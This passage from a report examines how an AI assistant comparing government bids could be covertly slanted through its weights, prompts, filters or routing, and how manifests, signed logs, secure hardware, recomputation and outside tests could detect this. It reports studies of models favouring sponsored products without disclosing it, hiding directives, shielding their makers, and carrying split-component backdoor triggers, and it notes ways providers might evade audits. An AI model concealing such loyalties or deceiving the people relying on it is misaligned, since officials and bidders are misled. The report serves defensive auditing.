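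Banerjee's later report with Aarne also ranks other routes below poisoned training data, but on the different grounds that they are easier to detect. The report's examples are crude changes to the weights, such as setting many of them to zero or adding random noise. These show up in the file or in a sudden loss of performance, whereas a sentence in a prompt does not show up in either. Banerjee and Aarne also take pretraining more seriously as a route than Banerjee did in 2025, since outsiders can attempt it, although they are unsure whether it could produce a sophisticated loyalty.

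The objection therefore holds for a popular chatbot whose prompt users can extract, but it is weak for the many smaller products whose prompts nobody outside the company reads.

### Would a well-trained model refuse?

A model trained to be honest might decline to favour A, or tell the official about the instruction. In Check Point's tests, Claude Code declined to follow the advertising instruction, but broader experiments have had mixed results.

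Wu and colleagues had 23 models recommend flights under a system prompt that suggested, but did not require, giving priority to sponsored airlines. Eighteen models recommended the more expensive sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate varied substantially by model, with Gemini 3 Pro at 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus at 28%. But a lower rate did not mean more openness about the sponsorship, which Claude 4.5 Opus failed to mention 98% of the time in the disclosure test.

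A firmer instruction seems to reduce the influence of the model's own values. Salvi and colleagues explicitly told their chatbots to persuade people and found no significant differences between the five models, which included Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Books and flights are different tasks, so this comparison is only suggestive.

Favouritism of this kind can be easy to remove. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated four of the experiments by Wu and colleagues on twelve models and found that a thirty-token request from the user removed the preference for sponsored products in every one, except when the products could harm the user. An official who routinely asked for a full table of both bids might undo the effect of a slanted prompt without knowing it was there.

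A model may reveal more in its reasoning than in its answer. In *Selective Disclosure of Hidden Directives in Reasoning Models*, Shi, Tifft and Xing (2026) gave eight open-weight models hidden instructions and told them not to refer to any instructions. Some hidden instructions were harmful, such as promoting a fictional investment, and others were trivial, such as using British spelling.

Several models, including three from the Qwen family, mentioned their instructions more often in their reasoning when the hidden aim was harmful, by 13.9 percentage points for Qwen3-14B. Even when a keyword search found no such mention, a second model that read only the reasoning named the specific harmful aim in 82% of cases. On a matched set of cases, it succeeded 80.6% of the time with the reasoning and 58.2% with only the final answer, which is all that most officials would see.

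The model revealed an instruction mainly when it conflicted with the expert role the model was playing, and whether the instruction was harmful had no clear effect of its own. A preference for established suppliers fits the role of a procurement adviser quite well, so the model's reasoning might give little sign of it. Shi and colleagues could also switch concealment on and off with a steering vector, so a model's tendency to reveal its instructions depends on what the rest of the serving stack does to the model.

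Good training doesn't protect against disloyalty when the model never receives a disloyal instruction. An honest model can't stop a filter from deleting its warning about A, or a router from sending B's bid to a more careful reader.

### Loyalties that prompts and code don't reveal

Conversely, an auditor who checked only the prompts, documents and code could miss a loyalty in the weights. A reviewer could read every line of the instructions in a product built on one of Lamerton and Roger's loyal models and find nothing wrong.

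Commercial models may have subtler tendencies of this sort. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) describes a test in which 21 models from seven AI companies were prompted, with 25 templates, to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. Some models played down their maker's controversies more than other companies' models did. Ordinary users would not notice, because the pattern shows up only in fairly large statistical tests. The study does not establish whether any company intended it. If the tendency is in the weights, it would matter to a ministry using an assistant to compare bids from AI companies, including the assistant's developer.

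A loyalty may also work only when two parts are present together. *LoRAScan* (2026), a paper on detecting backdoors in adapters, describes earlier work on triggers whose pieces sit in different components of a prompt. The behaviour appears only when all the pieces are present, so an incomplete set looks harmless. Two of the routes in Banerjee's table would also be split between locations. A coded instruction does nothing unless someone has trained the model to understand the code, and a planted document can act as a trigger only if the weights make the model respond to it.

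Suppose altered weights favour A only when the system prompt contains a certain ordinary phrase. The table uses invented numbers to show the average score for A minus the score for B on identical bids.

| | Neutral prompt | Prompt with the phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Altered weights | 0.0 | +0.9 |

An auditor who tests the altered weights with a neutral prompt gets 0.0. So does a colleague who tests the ministry's prompt on the original model. Both results are correct, and adding them together still gives no hint of the preference. Statisticians call this an interaction:

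```
interaction = (altered, phrase) − (altered, neutral)
              − (original, phrase) + (original, neutral)
            = 0.9 − 0.0 − 0.0 + 0.0 = 0.9
```

Testing every combination would soon become impractical. Ten parts with only two possible versions each make 2¹⁰ = 1,024 systems. But the ministry uses one combination at a time, so the auditor can test that one if there is a way to establish which one it is.

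## How can anyone check that the running system is the one that was audited?

The auditor can record which combination of parts passed the tests, and the ministry can compare the running system with that record. The record, called a configuration manifest, is a signed list of hashes for every part that can change an answer. The hashes identify the parts, and the signature shows who approved the list.

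Suppose the contractor's prompt includes the sentence "Where two bids are close, prefer the cheaper supplier". A week after the audit, somebody changes "cheaper" to "older", which helps firm A. The hashes below are invented, and real ones are much longer.

| Part | At the audit | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 3fa09c71 | 3fa09c71 |
| Adapter | b82e5d06 | b82e5d06 |
| System prompt and chat template | 7c1e40d2 | **e94b17a8** |
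| Corpus snapshot and ranking settings | 51d7f3be | 51d7f3be |
| Tool definitions and scaffold code | 0a66c92f | 0a66c92f |
| Filters and rewriting rules | d4387e1b | d4387e1b |
| Sampling settings and steering vectors | 92fb0c45 | 92fb0c45 |
| Routing rules | 6e13a8d9 | 6e13a8d9 |
| Whole manifest | c05b72e4 | **18f9d63a** |

The last row is a hash of all the hashes above it, so the ministry can compare that value first and look at the other rows only if it has changed. Someone who checked only the weights would find nothing wrong.

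A hash shows that a text has changed but not whether the change matters. Correcting a spelling mistake would alter the hash as completely as a serious change would, so the contractor also has to keep the text each hash was computed from.

Some of the checks needed for this already exist. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes a service whose approved configuration fixes the program packages, the startup commands and the hashes of the model's files. A loader checks the downloaded weights, settings and tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) against those hashes before the serving program may load the model. *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* (2026) applies the idea to individual tool calls, using a signed manifest that lists the tool, its inputs and the permissions requested.

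The manifest can include the code that fetches web pages and an agent's memories, but not the future content of either. If every log entry includes the hash of the whole manifest, the ministry can tell which configuration produced a particular bid comparison.

### Controlling changes

A manifest is useful only if the contractor can't quietly replace it. Change control usually starts with review by two people. The server can enforce this by refusing to load any part whose hash doesn't have two valid signatures.

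A tamper-evident log then records each change. In a simple version, every entry includes the hash of the entry before it:

```
e_n = hash( e_(n−1), time, editor, reviewers, old hash, new hash )
```

Altering an old entry changes its hash and every later hash, so anyone who kept a copy of a later hash can detect the alteration. *Verifiable Manifest Signing* uses a related structure, a Merkle tree, which lets a reader check one entry without downloading the whole log. The third control automatically alerts the ministry and the auditor whenever a hash changes.

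In May 2025, someone edited the prompt of xAI's Grok, and it began bringing up "white genocide" in unrelated replies. Each control would have addressed a different failure in that incident.

| What went wrong | Control | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| The editor got round the review process | Two signatures, checked by the server | The server would have refused the new prompt |
| xAI did not disclose who was responsible | Tamper-evident log with an outside copy | Investigators could have traced the edit to an account |
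| The edit went live at about 3:15 a.m. and lasted several hours | Automatic alert | Staff on duty could have reversed it within minutes |

Neowin reports that xAI already had a review process when the failure in the first row occurred. A rule that depends on employees following it is weaker than a server that rejects unsigned files.

Two employees could still collude to approve a bad edit, or the company's owner could order them to approve it. The log and the alert would then matter more than the signatures, provided that someone outside the company receives them. The signatures must also cover the code that assembles the prompt, because a change to that code can change the instructions the model receives. xAI blamed Grok's antisemitic posts that July on a code update that brought back old instructions.

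### Published prompts

Publishing a system prompt lets anyone check it for strange instructions. The Future of Life Institute's *System Prompt Transparency* (2025) compared eight AI developers and found that only Anthropic and xAI published the system prompts of their leading chatbots.

xAI's published prompts appear to be out of date. On GitHub, where the company now calls itself SpaceXAI, the prompt collection was last updated on 18 November 2025, although other projects on the same page had updates as recent as September 2026. Meanwhile the company had released Grok 4.6, without the system card that would normally document a model, as Forkast reports. The company may have left its prompts alone for ten months, but that seems unlikely, since it edited them several times in July 2025 alone. That month, Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, had urged xAI to make the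 collection update automatically whenever a new prompt went live, because copying prompts by hand was clearly not working.

The system prompts Anthropic publishes are current but incomplete. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), an Indonesian-language page with the prompt for one model, is dated 9 November 2026 and lists Claude Fable 5.2 among the latest models. Anthropic's *System prompts* says that, for current models, the company publishes only one version of the core prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. Chats with web search use other versions. The published updates also don't apply to the API, so the ministry can't use them to learn about a contractor's product built on the API.

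Anthropic leaves more than the search instructions unpublished. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, notes that the company doesn't publish the prompts for Claude Code or for Cowork, its agent for office work. He also asked Fable 5.1 about a tool for ending conversations, which the published prompt no longer mentioned. The model described rules for using the tool and attributed them to extra blocks of text that cover tools, memory and search. A model's account of its own instructions can be wrong, but Anthropic's pages support this one. They confirm that unpublished versions exist, and the Opus 5 prompt lists six kinds of reminder or warning that the company may add during a conversation.

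The dated history is still valuable. Willison has turned it into a record where anyone can see which lines changed between two versions, and a program now checks for changes every day.

Even if the page were complete and current, outsiders couldn't tell whether the published prompt is the one the server uses. A company could publish an impartial prompt and serve a different one to everybody, or only to one ministry. Users can sometimes get a chatbot to repeat its prompt, which is a partial check. Publication also commits the company to a text that a leak or a former employee could later contradict. The confidential outside review that Lin and colleagues propose has the same gap unless the reviewer's certificate includes the prompt's hash and the ministry has some way to check which prompt is running.

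### Signed receipts

*AEX* (Guan, 2026) describes a scheme in which a service signs a receipt for each answer. The service hashes the request and the answer and signs the two hashes together. Software that is allowed to rewrite the request or edit the answer along the way adds a signed record of that step. If a change is not recorded, verification fails.

With such receipts, the ministry could confirm that the contractor's app had passed on the developer's answer intact. Guan states that a receipt doesn't prove that the service used particular weights, or that it used no hidden prompts or hidden retrieval. A receipt is also only as trustworthy as its signer, since a developer that had slanted an answer towards A could still sign a valid receipt for it.

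### Secure hardware

Some processors can run software in a protected area that the machine's own administrator can't read or alter, called a trusted execution environment. Remote attestation uses this hardware to report what is running on a distant machine:

1. The processor hashes the software as it loads.
2. It signs the hashes with a key that the manufacturer controls.
3. The ministry's computer checks the signature and compares the hashes with the manifest before sending any bids.

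The weights can stay secret during this check. *Attestable Audit* (2026) describes an open-source server running a proprietary model. Anyone can read the server's code and confirm that it hashes the weights honestly, and the hardware confirms that this code is running. A certificate from the audit links the same hash to test results, such as a score for resisting instructions hidden in documents. The ministry then knows that the model answering its questions passed the audit.

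The overhead depends on the hardware. An earlier prototype in *Attestable Audits* (2025) was slow and expensive, largely because it ran the model on ordinary processors. It also needed a compressed copy of the model. The paper estimates that the overhead might be about fivefold on suitable graphics processors. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), which covers an agency task much like the ministry's, gives no single figure because the overhead depends on document length and how the system handles memory. It advises agencies to measure the overhead on their own systems. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), which measured both kinds of secure hardware, considers such hardware the only practical way at present to protect a running language model from the people who operate the machine.

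The ministry would still have to trust the chip's manufacturer, the software built into the chip and the service that checks attestations. The grant paper suggests using hardware from several vendors for high-stakes decisions. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) adds that the method requires particular graphics processors and doesn't work on Google's TPU or Amazon's Trainium chips, so a developer that runs its models on those can't offer it.

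Attesting the server does not verify the system prompt if the contractor's app sends it along with each question. The server treats that prompt as ordinary input and will process "prefer the older supplier" like any other sentence. Either the app needs attestation too, or the server has to log a hash of the full context so that the auditor can compare it with the manifest.

### Recomputing the answers

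An auditor who has the weights can also rerun a request and compare the answers. The auditor can't expect an exact match, because small rounding differences build up. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which 1,000 runs of the same request gave 80 different answers, even though the model was set to always choose the highest-scoring token.

Karvonen and colleagues get round this by comparing the answers token by token. A common way to pick a token at random is to add random noise to every logit and take the highest total. The noise comes from a seed, so an auditor who knows the seed can reproduce it:

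```
total_i = z_i + T × noise_i(seed)
gap     = highest total − total of the token the service chose
```

Suppose "A" and "B" both have a logit of 2.0, the temperature T is 1, and the seed gives noise of 0.1 for "A" and 0.7 for "B". The totals are 2.1 and 2.7, so a service running the audited system should write "B". If it writes "A" instead, it has chosen a token whose total is 0.6 lower. Rounding can reverse a near-tie, but it wouldn't explain a series of large gaps in favour of "A". A hidden bias of 1 on "A" would make the service write "A" here, because it would raise the total for "A" to 3.1, above the 2.7 for "B".

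In the experiments, more than 98% of tokens matched when the provider was honest. The method could distinguish a model compressed to 4 bits per weight from the original almost perfectly after 300 tokens. Subtler changes, such as compressing only the model's working memory, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. The smallest changes were sometimes hard to detect when the auditor had to allow for different hardware. For one Qwen model, the method couldn't reliably tell a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0 then, although other ways of combining the scores helped.

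The checks are cheap. The service doesn't have to send anything extra, and reading a finished answer is often three to five times faster than writing one. Karvonen and colleagues put the price of generating text at a few dollars per million tokens and recommend checking a random sample. A sample is good at finding faults that affect every answer, but it could easily miss a loyalty that appears in one answer in a thousand. The ministry could afford to check everything. If it makes 500 comparisons a year and each involves 50,000 tokens, that is

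```
500 × 50,000 = 25 million tokens
25 × $3      = $75 a year
```

at an assumed $3 per million tokens, before the cost of setting up the machines.

A second version of the method compares compressed copies of the model's internal activity. It can detect 4-bit compression from two tokens, but it can't verify how the service picked its words. A provider could add a bias towards "A", let the model process the resulting text normally and supply activity records that match that text perfectly. Token-by-token comparison is therefore the better check for altered token scores.

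Both versions of the test require the weights, so the public can check services that run open-weight models but not closed ones. The developer of a closed model could check its own servers or give an auditor access. The token comparison also requires the seed unless the temperature is zero. If a provider knows that outsiders test only at temperature zero, it can run the audited system at that setting and a different one at all others.

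The tests also used faults that bear little resemblance to a covert loyalty. Karvonen and colleagues tested compression, wrong settings and simulated bugs. *IMMACULATE* (2026), which describes another auditing scheme, tested compression and replacing a model with one less than half its size. Nobody has measured how well either method detects a loyal copy of the same model that changes a few words in a few bid comparisons. Recomputation should at least reveal any word that the audited model would not have chosen.

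The auditor must also recompute with the right context. If the logged prompt is slanted and the auditor recomputes from it, every token will match, so the first step is to compare the logged prompt with the manifest.

### Mathematical proofs

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a computation followed the rules without revealing its secret inputs. For a closed model, this would let the ministry check an answer without having the weights or trusting a chip manufacturer. But these proofs take a long time to generate. Karvonen and colleagues cite a 2025 system that took about 2,646 seconds per token for a 7-billion-parameter model. Song reports that the most efficient earlier system needs 71 to 93 times as long to prove an answer as a fast server takes to process the same text.

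In Song's own system, the provider publishes a commitment to its weights, hidden prompts and sampling rule, then proves that only a random selection of the calculations was done correctly. For a very small model, with 600 million parameters, one proof took 450 seconds to generate on a graphics processor and about 10 milliseconds to check. Because the commitment covers the hidden system prompt, switching to another prompt makes the proof fail.

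The proof's default setting would let a provider replace just under half the tokens in every answer and still pass. Requiring the provider to get more than 90% of the tokens right raises the number of calculations to prove from 315 to 2,073. Even that threshold would be far too loose for the ministry, since changing one token can turn "The better bid is B" into a recommendation for A. Song chose the defaults to catch providers who save money by running a cheaper model, and lists small changes to the output as something the system doesn't prevent. The system also doesn't check whether tools returned true information.

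Proofs, recomputation and secure hardware can all establish what ran, but not whether it had a covert loyalty. If the audited weights already favoured A, or the auditor read "prefer the older supplier" and thought it reasonable, all three methods would confirm that the system was running as approved. Song's proof also doesn't reveal the hidden prompt, so the ministry would know that the prompt hadn't changed, but someone would still have to read it to check it for a loyalty.

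### Testing from outside

Without any cooperation from the provider, an outsider can ask the same questions regularly and look for a change in the answers. Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, tested a way to do this. Software turns each answer into a vector that represents its meaning, averages the vectors for the old batch and the new one, and measures how similar the two averages are:

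```
s = similarity( average of old answers, average of new answers )
p = share of random reshuffles with similarity ≤ s
```

For the second line, the software mixes the old and new answers to each question, then repeatedly divides them at random into two batches and recalculates the similarity. If hardly any random divisions give batches as different as the real ones, the difference is probably not chance. Kröger and Barkett raised an alarm when the share of such divisions, p, was below 0.05.

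Each experiment used five general questions and compared a neutral system prompt with a biased one. Some trials left the prompt unchanged, to count false alarms. The first two rows combine the results for GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Claude Sonnet 4.

| Change to the prompt | Changes detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| A religious identity | 222 of 231 (96%) | 3 of 69 (4%) |
| Belief in a conspiracy theory | 185 of 186 (99%) | 2 of 114 (2%) |
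| Grok 4's real prompt, edited towards conservative Christianity | 37 of 37 | 0 of 13 |

The conspiracy result is the most relevant to a covert loyalty. The prompt told the model not to mention its belief, and the questions were about politics in general, yet the answers still shifted enough to detect. The Grok 4 test shows that the method can work with a long prompt from a real product. However, all 37 detections involved the same edit, and 13 trials are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A test with a 20% false-alarm rate would produce no false alarms in 13 trials about one time in 18.

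The method can also flag harmless changes. Earlier work found that even a typing error in a system prompt can produce a detectable shift. Anyone running the test daily at the 0.05 threshold should also expect about 18 false alarms a year from chance alone. Kröger and Barkett tested only changes to prompts. Because the method detects only changes, it would miss an assistant that had favoured A from its first day. It would also miss a loyalty that appears only for hospital beds if none of the test questions were about them.

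Similar comparisons can detect a substituted model, a problem that earlier audits found at a substantial minority of API services. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) compares how often models give each answer to an everyday question with a one-token answer. For example, if asked to name a colour, the audited model might say "blue" 60% of the time and the ministry's assistant 45% of the time. With 200 answers from each, chance would produce a gap that large in well under 1% of tests. The paper argues that a dishonest provider would find it hard to recognise such an ordinary question and treat it specially. A shift in the answers shows that something is different but not which part, since the provider could have changed the prompt instead of the model.

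The auditor should repeat these tests through every route that officials use, including the web app, the phone app and the API, with search on and off. In the study by Scarso and colleagues, Grok 4's ratings changed on the web but not through the API.

Outside tests are more informative when combined with a manifest. If the assistant's answers shift on the day the prompt's hash changes, the auditor knows to read the prompt. If they shift while every hash stays the same, either something outside the manifest has changed, such as the web pages the assistant finds, or the manifest is false.

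### What law and procurement rules require

American federal rules come closest to addressing a biased AI product directly. An executive order of July 2025 requires the language models that agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. In December, White House budget director Vought (2025) issued a memorandum, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, telling agencies how to apply the order. Digital Policy Alert's *Memorandum on increasing public trust in artificial intelligence through unbiased AI principles* lists the memorandum as in force since 11 March 2026. It will lapse on 11 December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

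These rules don't require every vendor to disclose its system prompt. The executive order mentions disclosure as one way for a vendor to be open about ideological judgements, alongside sharing specifications, evaluations and other documents. According to GovWin IQ's *White House Expands Stance on Federal AI Regulation*, agencies must obtain at least an acceptable use policy, a model, system or data card, resources for users, and a way for users to give feedback. A vendor could supply all of these and change the prompt the next day. Writing in Lawfare, Hickok (2026) also criticises the memorandum for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

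The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, has proposed a more detailed contract clause on AI. The version of 17 June replaced a draft from March (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, 2026). Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that the new version exempts trade secrets from its documentation requirements, and a contractor might well argue that its system prompt is a trade secret. The clause was still a proposal on 3 August 2026, when an industry group, the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, responded to it in *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026).

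In the European Union, the requirement to disclose a system prompt comes from a voluntary code of practice that helps developers comply with the AI Act. Measure 7.1 of the code, as quoted by the Future of Life Institute, requires signatories to include the system prompt in their report on a model. The report must also explain which principles the model should follow and how it should rank conflicting instructions. This part of the code applies to the most capable general-purpose models, and the report goes to the EU's AI Office, not the public. The European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on such models since 2 August 2026. However, the measure covers the model developer's prompt, not a line that a contractor adds for one ministry.

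The ministry could not learn from any of these documents which prompt, adapter, filter or router was in use on the day it compared the bids. To find out, it would need a contract that requires a signed manifest, notice of every change and enough access for its auditor to recompute answers. A contractor could hardly refuse the manifest to protect its secrets, because the manifest can list hashes, which reveal almost nothing about the text they were computed from.
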